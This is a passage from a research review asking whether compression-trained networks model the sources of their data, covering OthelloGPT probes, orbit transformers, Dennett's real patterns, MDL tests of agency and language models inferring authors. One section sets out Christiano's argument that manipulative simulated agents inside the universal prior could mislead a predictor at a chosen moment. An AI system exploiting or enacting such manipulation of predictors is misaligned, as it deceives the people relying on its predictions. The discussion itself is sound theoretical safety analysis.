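*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the bins. A transformer starts training with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, just as it starts with none about which words are related. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds of points. Without an accurate map of positions, a network cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone forces.

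Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using plain numbers for the coordinates. They also added noise to the past positions, which taught the networks to recover from small errors. The table shows how well linear functions could estimate two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal activity.

| Past positions available | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
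| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The networks given 100 past positions used a method like Kepler's, fitting an ellipse to those positions and continuing the curve, while those given only two represented the force, as in Newton's method. The networks that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately over long stretches, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

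Liu and colleagues hold that only the Newtonian solution captures the mechanism. But the minimum description length principle gives little reason to expect that solution here, because every orbit in these data is an ellipse, and Kepler's and Newton's descriptions need about the same few numbers for each one. Queloz and Beckmann point out that Newton's laws give the shorter total description once the data also include moons, comets, tides and falling objects. Human text covers all of these, so its shortest description might include Newton's laws even if the shortest description of an orbit catalogue does not. But by the same reasoning, a short and accurate description of a data set can leave out what caused it, which weakens step 3 whenever the data show only one aspect of their source.

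### The board inside OthelloGPT

Researchers have argued longest about OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million weights that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had earlier worked on with three colleagues. It learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from 20 million games of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT receives only the list of moves, not the board or the rules, yet more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

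*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. They used probes, which are small models trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time about whether a square was black, white or empty, while probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. When later researchers asked instead whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes were right over 99% of the time. When the researchers altered the activity in the directions the probes identified, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

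*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later compared the probes with a simple baseline that labels each disc by who placed it, ignoring every change of colour. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks the changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. OthelloGPT does contain a world model by the definition of Li and colleagues.

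Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion by testing behaviour. They randomly labelled each possible board 0 or 1 and trained networks on a few labelled games. A network that represents games by their boards should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer previously trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one without that training scored 0.71. The Othello-trained transformer was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84.

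Results were mixed in a simpler test, where a marker moves left or right along a line of five positions and the network sees only the moves. Training raised the transformer's score for treating the same position consistently from 0.27 to 0.48, while an LSTM reached 0.78. In both this test and Othello, the networks tended to treat states as the same if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the Othello board, it often drew the wrong board, but one with exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

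These results are compatible, because a probe shows that information is present, while the behavioural test shows whether the network uses it for something new. Merging boards is also reasonable for a system trained to predict the next move. In random play, the next move depends only on which moves are legal, and a transformer recomputes the position from the full list of moves at each step, so it never has to carry a complete board forward.

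The training games matter as well. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves rises during a game but reaches only 7.1% by move 58. They cite an earlier study by Vafa and colleagues, in which a version trained on championship games treated the same board differently depending on the opening that led to it. That version also produced mostly invalid games when even a few of its moves were replaced with other legal ones.

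### A thousand small rules

Finding a board inside OthelloGPT does not show how the network calculates it. In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons found a neuron that fires when someone has just played on A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule applies only to that spot on the board, and it makes mistakes when B4 or C4 already belongs to the player, which later layers have to correct. The researchers' best guess was that OthelloGPT works out the board with a large collection of such rules, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single short algorithm.

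Singh and colleagues automated the search by training a decision tree for each neuron. Each tree uses a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how strongly its neuron fires. In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for at least 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing these neurons with the trees' outputs left the network's play largely intact, while deleting them damaged it badly.

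They also switched off the neurons that detect one pattern that makes a move legal. On squares away from the centre, this almost eliminated the move from the network's predictions in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do what the trees describe, but in most cases other parts of the network kept the move in its predictions.

Some of this untidiness may come from the architecture. A person updates the board after each move, which can take 60 steps in a row. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, and a layer cannot use the boards that later layers computed for earlier moves, so the model has to make many checks at once. A program that tests for legal moves with a few loops also runs a long series of local checks, which would look just as unrelated without the source code. If one short rule could generate all of OthelloGPT's checks,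 they would be the expanded form of a compact algorithm.

Local rules can compress the data very well, even when each one is listed separately. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. Specifying the square, direction and length of each takes about 12 bits, or about 12,000 bits for the whole list. A program with loops would be shorter, but both are tiny compared with the data.

The table compares three ways to encode the 20 million training games. It treats every game as 60 moves long and assumes that a predictor that can identify the legal moves needs 3 bits per move, as it would if eight moves were always legal. It also assumes that OthelloGPT predicts almost as well.

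| Description | Model, billions of bits | Games, billions of bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No square used twice, no other rules | almost 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| OthelloGPT, 16 bits per weight | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Short program containing the rules | almost 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

OthelloGPT compresses its data even when its weights are counted, and the total code length is only about 11% longer than with a short program that encodes the rules of Othello. With ten times as many games, the difference would be about 1%. But the weights take tens of thousands of times as many bits as the rules. A network can therefore come close to the minimum total code length without containing anything like the short program.

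### Arithmetic by approximation

Language models show a similar pattern in arithmetic. A 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues, cited in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), found that the models often combined many rules of thumb, such as one that applies only to numbers in a certain range, instead of using one general method. Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly by estimating that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 comes to about 92. If another part of the network supplies the last digit, 5, this estimate is enough to give the exact answer, because 95 is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

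Combining a rough size with an exact last digit is a fairly general method, so the word "heuristic" can make such networks sound more haphazard than they are. Older models were less consistent. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues note that one cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether it had one procedure for adding or just more separate procedures that worked.

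### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues found a case where one can see the difference between a compact model and many local rules. On the website Picbreeder, a small network drew each picture by taking a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returning a colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them to produce the next generation. Each picture shows its network's output for every possible input. Researchers can draw each neuron's response in the same way to see how the network builds up the picture.

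For one of these pictures, a skull, the researchers used SGD to train a network with the same layout from random weights until it drew an effectively identical skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and later layers build on it. Different neurons handle the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the whole network uses only 24 distinct patterns. The SGD-trained network has no symmetry in any of its 12 inner layers and assembles the two halves of the skull from an irregular patchwork.

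The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight makes the mouth taller, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, every change distorts the picture in a way unrelated to the features of a skull. The researchers saw the same kind of distortion with ReLU neurons and in two other pictures.

Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, possibly in language models too. The evolved network stores most of the pattern once and uses it for both halves, so the same architecture could hold a more compact description than the one SGD found.

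The difference between the evolved skull and the one trained with SGD may have more to do with having a fixed target than with gradient descent. The evolved skull descended from symmetrical pictures that visitors had chosen long before anything looked like a skull. In 2011, researchers ran the same kind of evolution with a fixed picture as the target, and it produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the visitors with an AI model that could see the pictures. A skull bred this way was far less fragile than the one trained with SGD, but single weights did not control its features as neatly as in the original evolved skull.

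A network trained on a single picture of a skull is also weak evidence about language models, because it has no other skulls to make symmetry useful as a general rule. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on very many skulls might learn a single representation of symmetry, but they did not test this.

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can find better-organised solutions when something else steers it towards them. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and symmetrical patterns appeared in the smaller network. They measured organisation as the share of weights they could disturb while an AI judge still recognised the picture. Networks cut to the same size by three other methods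 scored zero, so having few weights does not guarantee that a network is well organised.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, rewarded networks directly for regularity. During training, a second network learns to compress the main network's internal activity, and the main network's loss is lower when that activity is easier to compress. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly developed much more regular internal patterns. With the same reward, a transformer learning division modulo 97 with weight decay generalised in about one-twelfth as many steps. These results suggest that ordinary training does not already favour the most compressible organisation.

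### Evidence for shared structure

Other findings suggest that networks learn shared, reusable structure. The rotation algorithm for modular addition applies one method to every pair of numbers. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Maar that found circuits in OthelloGPT that carry changes of ownership across the board from one move to the next. These circuits are much closer to a general rule than the neuron for A4 is.

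In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned highly similar board features. These features are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one architecture. But all seven models needed the same information to predict the same games, so they could represent the board similarly while calculating it in different ways.

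Theory gives some reason to expect agreement. In 2025, Tianren Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, networks trained on many tasks that depend on the same hidden variables will recover those variables. One condition is a bias towards functions whose terms each combine only a few variables, and the result is sensitive to the architecture. Predicting text involves many tasks that depend on the same facts, so the theorem may apply to language models, but nobody has shown that they meet its conditions. A 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby is often taken to mean that the simplest system able to control something must contain a model of it, but Li and colleagues think its premises are very unlikely to hold for neural networks.

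Recent work on individual neurons also suggests that large models are more orderly than many researchers had assumed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata used this estimate to argue against the usual view that a single neuron mixes several unrelated concepts. In November, Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

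These findings are evidence against the claim that large networks are thoroughly entangled, but weaker evidence about whether they are fractured. The Othello neuron for A4 has one clear function, yet it is also a clear example of a local rule. A network could consist entirely of readable neurons and still store the same idea in many places. Sheppard and colleagues make a related point when they distinguish describing a representation from judging how good it is.

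### Why prediction alone may favour complicated models

Queloz and Beckmann explain why people prefer compact laws when networks may not. They suppose that a learner looks for the model M that minimises

L(D|M) + λL(M)

where D is the data and λ sets how much the length of the model matters. With λ = 1 this is the ordinary two-part code. People have strong reasons to keep M short. They have to remember it and work with it in their heads, show others that they understand, and teach it. A system trained only to predict has none of these reasons, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to reach what they call opaque understanding, which predicts very well by means of a model too complicated to explain.

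Even counting the bits that describe the model, the shortest description of human text would probably combine general models with a very large number of local rules, because with so much training text even a narrow rule can save more bits than it takes to describe.

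## Would the shortest description of human behaviour mention beliefs and goals?

One can examine step 3 of the compression argument without looking inside any network, because it concerns an ideal description of human text. The people who wrote the text had beliefs and goals, but mentioning these would not necessarily make the description shorter. Kepler's short description of an orbit leaves out the force that causes it, and a short description of human behaviour might likewise leave out beliefs and goals.

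### Patterns that save bits

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance is to calculate the outcome from the laws of physics and the state of the system's parts. The design stance is to assume that the system will do what its designer built it to do, as people assume about an alarm clock. The intentional stance is to ascribe beliefs and goals to the system and work out what it would be sensible to do given them. *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the example of a chess-playing computer. Tracing the electrical signals through the machine would work in principle, but it is much easier to assume that the machine wants to win and will choose a good move.

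In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs are real or a convenient fiction, and answered in terms of code length. He printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, with bars made by alternating ten black dots and ten white ones. Random noise then changed some of the dots. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise changes nine dots, a sender can use far fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the nine exceptions at about 10 bits each. If it changes a quarter of the dots, listing the exceptions by number takes about 2,200 bits, but an efficient code needs only 730, so knowing about the bars still shortens the message. If it changes half of them, knowing about the bars doesn't shorten the message.

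On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has found that description. He argues that beliefs and goals qualify because they make people predictable. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick flies towards them, which nobody could do by tracing photons and nerve signals. The predictions are often partial. Dennett notes that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. With 30 legal moves, that reduces the number of bits needed to send the next move from 4.9 to 1.6.

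Some of the savings in Dennett's examples are in computing time, not bits. He imagines a chess computer built inside Conway's Game of Life, on a grid of perhaps 10 trillion cells. One rule and the starting grid determine everything that follows, so the rule and a compact description of the starting grid exactly specify the whole game. That description would probably include the chess program, which determines much of the layout, but it need not state that the program is trying to win. The intentional stance is useful because it lets a chess player guess the next move from the board, without calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

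In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) restates Dennett's idea with two-part codes. He compares three models of the string 0110111001101110, adding one bit to a model's length for each digit it gets wrong. Repeating 01 takes 2 bits and leaves 10 errors, repeating 01101111 takes 8 bits and leaves 2, and copying the string takes 16 bits and leaves none. Repeating 01101111 has the shortest total of the three, at 10 bits. But the string is exactly 01101110 written twice, so repeating 01101110 takes only 8 bits and leaves no errors. The shortest model in a comparison may therefore not be the shortest possible, and the same is true of descriptions that use beliefs and goals.

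Dennett thinks a pattern can be real without existing as a separate part inside the system. Birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and in his view people can follow rules of sensible thought the same way. Even if mentioning beliefs and goals shortens the description of a person's behaviour, the brain need not store them as distinct items.

Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. The more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be (Santa Fe Institute, *Really real patterns*). For a well-founded pattern, a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern's. With a long enough table, one could match the falling temperatures of a cooling rock to the moves of a chess game, but all the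 information about the game would be in the table. A program that reads board positions from a chess computer's memory can be short and will work for every game. Li and colleagues use the same idea when they require that a simple function can read a world model from a network.

### A walker on a grid

A small example shows when a goal saves bits. Suppose someone records 200 moves by a walker on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move goes up, down, left or right, and the receiver of the record knows the grid's layout and where each trip starts. The walker is heading for a particular cell, and this goal correctly predicts 95% of its moves. The other ten each go in one of the three remaining directions.

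| Description | Bits for the model | Bits for the moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move separately | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| A table with one move for each cell, plus corrections | 200 | 73 | 273 |
| The goal, plus corrections | 7, plus a planner | 73 | 80, plus a planner |

Naming one cell out of 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. With either model, an expected move takes log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits. An unexpected move takes log₂(1/0.05) + log₂ 3 ≈ 5.9 bits, because the sender must also say which of the other three directions the walker took.

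The planner is a program that takes a goal and a map and works out the next step from any cell. If it is shorter than about 193 bits, the shortest description uses the goal even for one walker. A realistic planner might take 1,000 bits, but the sender sends it only once. Each walker with its own goal saves about 193 bits, so with six walkers the total description is shorter even with the planner included. Human text has a vast number of writers, so the length of a planner that applied to all of them would hardly matter.

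Mentioning beliefs can save bits in the same way. The grid has 180 places where a wall could separate two neighbouring cells. Suppose a walker wrongly believes there is a wall in one of them and takes detours around it. Naming the place takes about 7.5 bits. Treating the detours as mistakes takes 5.9 bits for each unexpected move, so including the false belief shortens the description once it explains two of these moves.

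The example favours describing the goal in some ways. A table needs entries only for the cells that the walker visits, so if it visits 40, the goal saves 73 bits instead of 193. If the receiver does not know the layout, the sender must also include a map, which could take up to 180 bits. On an open grid, the goal also hardly differs from a simple rule such as "go right until column 7, then up". Goals are more useful when there are obstacles, the goal changes, or many walkers share one map.

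### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a test for agency. They describe a device directly by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. The agent usually takes the best action for its goal, with some chance of error. Before seeing any behaviour, an observer gives "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule then gives

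P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

If the agent description encodes the moves in 10 fewer bits than the device description, the odds in its favour are about 1,000 to 1.

They tried this on a yellow triangle that moves around a maze with four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, such as an empty cell or a wall. There are 24 such combinations, which allow about 280 trillion tables of responses. An agent pursues one of the four balloons. The code lengths below average over all the tables for a device or all the goals for an agent, and over different error rates.

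| Behaviour of the triangle | Device, bits | Agent, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Follows the walls | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The device description gives a shorter code for circling and wall-following, and the agent description gives a shorter code whenever the triangle heads for a balloon, even by a poor route. For the random moves, both take slightly more than the 200 bits needed to send each move separately. The most informative case is the triangle that changed goals partway. An agent description with a single fixed goal takes 133 bits, which is longer than the device description, but a slightly richer psychology that lets the goal change takes only 44.

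Orseau and colleagues chose the four goals by hand, which makes the agent description short. A realistic search would have to consider many more possible goals, and the description would need more bits to specify the right one. Their model of mistakes is also crude, because it treats all wrong moves as equally likely. A weak chess player who falls into a trap is still trying to win and is not choosing moves at random, so a good description would also have to include what the player fails to see.

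The distinction between agents and devices becomes less clear when the observer considers every possible device. Orseau and colleagues discuss a version in which devices are arbitrary programs, weighted by length as in Solomonoff induction. One of these programs is an interpreter that can run any agent. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description, which is negligible when the record of behaviour is long. The shortest program for a person's behaviour could then contain a planner and a goal and still count as a device.

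To distinguish agents from devices, they suggest a prior that also penalises devices for running time. But their set-up doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so this could make almost everything look like an agent. To correct for this, they propose giving each goal a penalty of twice its length in bits. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends partly on how the observer penalises computing time.

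### Scoring behaviour against a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure that compares a goal with pure chance instead of with a rival mechanism. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. They suppose that a system pursuing a goal chooses action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) measures how much the action helps to achieve the goal and β is the system's competence. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at very high β the system almost always takes the best action. The score is the number of bits that the best-fitting β saves, compared with a code that treats all actions as equally likely.

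In the paper's simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits per decision, and one that always does scores the maximum of 1 bit. (The paper reports 0.19 and 0.69 because it uses natural logarithms.) A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

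The researchers also tested agents on a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. Agents that made more random moves scored lower. When the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four, the best possible agent's score fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those. The goal that best explains behaviour can therefore differ from the one that produced it.

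This measure counts only L(D|H), the length of the encoded behaviour, and not the length of the goal and the planner. By this measure, the walker's goal on the grid saves 327 bits, and so does the table with one move for each cell. MacDermott and colleagues avoid counting such tables as goals by scoring behaviour against chosen outcomes, such as the mouse getting the cheese. If the outcomes include the actions themselves, any deterministic behaviour can get the maximum score. They therefore think that scoring a language model against the text it writes would tell us little. They mention that the measure could instead penalise complicated goals, which would bring it closer to a two-part code.

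### Several minds for one behaviour

Behaviour alone does not determine a single set of beliefs and goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that for any deterministic behaviour, there is an imagined environment and goal for which only that behaviour is optimal. Their proof uses a trivial case in which the system believes that any other action would make success impossible. They regard this as a challenge for approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues, because it allows every deterministic system to count as an agent.

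Comparing code lengths largely meets this challenge. To describe the walker by such a belief, the sender would have to list every move the walker believes it must make, which takes as many bits as the table. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another, and counting the bits each attribution takes is one way to rank them.

Description length cannot always decide between two accounts of a person's beliefs and goals. A woman who takes an umbrella may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep the rain off. She would do the same if she wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas attract rain, and that description is about as short. Her other behaviour would probably rule it out, but Dennett argues that some disagreements could last forever. Two observers might predict the same person equally well with equally compact accounts of her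 beliefs, yet disagree about particular decisions, each treating their own wrong predictions as noise. In his view, there may be no further fact about which account is correct.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the related problem of how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food. The minimum description length principle partly solves this, because a more specific goal takes more bits to describe and is worth including only if the mouse turns down the alternatives. If the record contains no refusals, the principle favours the shorter description, but the mouse may still have the more specific goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, since each one measures how well a system fits a chosen formal model.

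Step 3 can still hold even if many of these objections are right, because it requires only that some account of people's beliefs and goals belongs in the shortest description of their text. But the objections weaken any inference from a short description to what a particular writer really wanted.

### When planning takes time

A planner can easily search a grid of 100 cells. In chess, with 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead means checking about 730 million sequences. A program that searched to the end of every possible game would be short, but no computer could finish running it. A predictor with limited computing power has to store some of the results of planning instead, as AlphaZero does in its learned patterns. The description of behaviour it can use may therefore contain many habits and few explicit goals.

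People's descriptions of one another are also short because the listener already knows so much. Someone who knows about trains, timetables and running can predict a great deal from "She wants to catch the train." A network starts training without this knowledge and would have to store it. That adds only a fixed number of bits, as an interpreter does when translating between programming languages, so it matters little for a very large body of text. Running time is a more serious problem, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers and may be unable to run a planner that takes thousands of steps.

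With unlimited time, however, the shortest description might not mention beliefs and goals. It could consist of the laws of physics, the starting conditions, enough bits to record chance events, and directions for finding the text in the simulated world. Nobody knows how long such a program would be. If it were the shortest, simulated people would appear as it ran, but the program would contain no separate model of them.

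Beliefs and goals are therefore most useful to a predictor that has time for some planning but far too little to simulate brains. People are predictors of this kind, and large language models may be too. Step 3 is more plausible for the shortest description within a computing limit than for the shortest description without one, which defines Kolmogorov complexity.

### Agents inside the universal prior

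In a 2016 post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents unconnected to the source of the data could influence Solomonoff induction. Its mixture includes every program, including simulations of universes in which intelligent life evolves. Some of the inhabitants might work out that a civilisation elsewhere bases important decisions on Solomonoff induction. They could then produce a sequence that matches the data for a while and later departs from it to influence those decisions.

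Such a program must specify the laws of the simulated universe and the place where it reads the inhabitants' output. The inhabitants can choose a place that takes few bits to specify. A program that simulates our universe instead must specify our universe's laws and the location of our data, which might take more bits. Christiano concluded that programs with manipulative inhabitants could have considerable weight in the mixture.

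One reply is that the mixture's code length can exceed that of an accurate, honest program by at most the length of that program. If a manipulative program gives the true outcome a probability of one in a million, its weight in the mixture falls by a factor of about a million, or 20 bits, relative to a program that predicted the outcome confidently. The bound limits the total error, but it still allows one disastrous mistake at a carefully chosen moment.

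A more practical reply is that no real predictor could run these programs. A prior that penalises running time gives almost no weight to a program that must simulate the evolution of a civilisation before it predicts anything, and gradient descent has no known way of finding such a program. Christiano's argument therefore applies mainly to an idealised predictor. It also shows that the shortest program could contain agents without containing a model of the people who produced the data.

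### What the first source-modelling theorem leaves open

The Compactness theorem in the preprint *Source-Modeling as Compression* guarantees only that, with enough data, the shortest codes use compact models that match the source's probabilities. This does not establish step 3, because a program can match those probabilities without working like the source.

Suppose a man rolls a ten-sided die, writes T when it lands on 0 and H otherwise. The shortest model of his output is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. This model contains no die and no man, yet it counts as a generator of the source because it produces the same probabilities. If several generators are equally short, the preprint requires only that the principle select one of them. But one might represent beliefs while another does not, and the theorem does not distinguish between them.

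The guarantee about length is also loose, because it lets the model exceed the minimum by any amount that becomes negligible per token as the data grow. For n tokens, it would allow an excess of n/log₂ n bits. For 15 trillion tokens, that is about 340 billion bits, more than twice the size of the weights in the 8-billion-weight model considered earlier. A stronger theorem may well hold under the same assumptions, but even an exact match in length would not determine how the model works inside.

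One could defend the preprint's argument by defining a model of experience by what the model can predict. A companion preprint, *Why Compression Creates Intelligence* (2025), takes this view, arguing that mimicry becomes modelling once it is accurate enough. By that definition, any model that matches the probabilities of human text is a model of human experience. The theorem then follows more easily, but it gives no reason to expect the model to contain beliefs and goals as distinct parts.

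Human text also depends on much more than minds. The preprint defines the generator as human thought interacting with its environment. A football report depends on the match as well as the reporter, and a weather diary depends mostly on the weather. The shortest description might use most of its bits to describe the world rather than the people who wrote about it, but nobody has measured the split.

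*When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) points out that what people write depends on events, intentions and beliefs that a reader cannot see. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves limits on how accurately anyone can recover a speaker's meaning from the words alone. The paper tests these limits on artificial languages in which words and context together always determine the meaning. The accuracy of networks given only the words stayed below the predicted limit.

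Beliefs can still be useful for prediction when missing context limits how well a model can identify a particular writer's beliefs. The model can assign probabilities to several possible goals for the writer and update them as the text continues, as the observer of the triangle does with the balloons. For many texts, a description of this kind may be shorter than one with a separate rule for every sequence of words.

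People constantly write about beliefs and goals, which is a better reason than the theorem to expect both in a short description of human text. A predictor of novels, gossip and court reports does better if it can infer that someone who has not read a letter will not act on its contents. The concept of belief would apply to a huge number of passages, so it could easily save more length than it adds. However, a description could use the concept to predict characters in a story without using it to predict the author.

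## Do language models represent the people who write their text?

A short description of human text may well use beliefs and goals, but step 4 of the compression argument is about actual networks, so researchers can check it by looking inside them. They can test whether a probe can read some trait of a person, such as their skill, from the network's internal activity. They can change that activity and see whether the output changes to match, which would show that the network uses the information. They can also remove the information and see whether the loss rises, which would show that the information saves bits. Researchers have run the first two tests many times but have hardly ever run the third.

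### What a predictor gains by identifying the author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models infer some of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that these inferences affect what the models write next. Someone who writes that rutabagas are sentient probably has other unusual beliefs, so guessing those beliefs helps predict the next sentence.

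Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements in set A, a third believe those in set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each of the 10,000 articles lists ten statements that one author believes, with no label for the author's type.

Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. A predictor that ignores the author must allow for both sets at every statement. If the author believes only A, this wastes one bit per statement, or ten bits per article. A predictor that infers the author's type from the text wastes about log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per article. It does slightly worse on authors who believe both sets, but on average it saves about 5 bits per article, or 51,000 bits over the whole encyclopedia.

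Andreas trained an LSTM with 512 units on these articles. A linear probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activity at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network from its average activity on A-type articles, it wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time and as an author who believes everything the rest of the time.

If each token is one statement, 98% is about the best accuracy possible, because one in 16 of the authors who believe everything will have drawn their first five statements from a single set. But counting the statements from each set would be just as accurate, so the probe alone is weak evidence of a learned world model under the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed. The change in what the network wrote is better evidence.

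Real authors have beliefs too complicated to list, and Andreas says the existing experiments on real models cover only a narrow part of them. He also warns that learning hidden variables from text alone often goes wrong, as researchers found over decades of trying to learn grammars without labelled examples.

### Sentiment and chess skill

In the first well-known case, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A simple threshold on this unit classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. When they held the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote mostly reviews with the matching sentiment.

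An earlier classifier that used short sequences of words had reached 91.9% accuracy on the same film reviews, so most reviews could already be classified from their wording. Surprisingly, a network trained without ratings had concentrated nearly all its information about sentiment in one number. Sentiment is also a very limited model of a person, since it describes the review as much as the reviewer.

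Chess skill is a better test, because a list of moves doesn't state how good the players are. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a transformer with 50 million weights to predict the next character in records of 16 million human games. He then trained a probe to distinguish players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network of the same design.

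To change the network's estimate, Karvonen averaged its activity separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a "skill vector". The table shows the network's score against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish when he added or subtracted this vector. Each figure covers 5,000 games and counts a draw as half a win.

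| Network and starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million weights, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million weights, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million weights, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million weights, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The falls are weak evidence, since damaging a network in almost any way makes it play worse. The large gains after random moves are harder to explain without an estimate of skill. Twenty random moves look like a beginner's play, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network then apparently predicted a beginner's moves, although it could play better ones.

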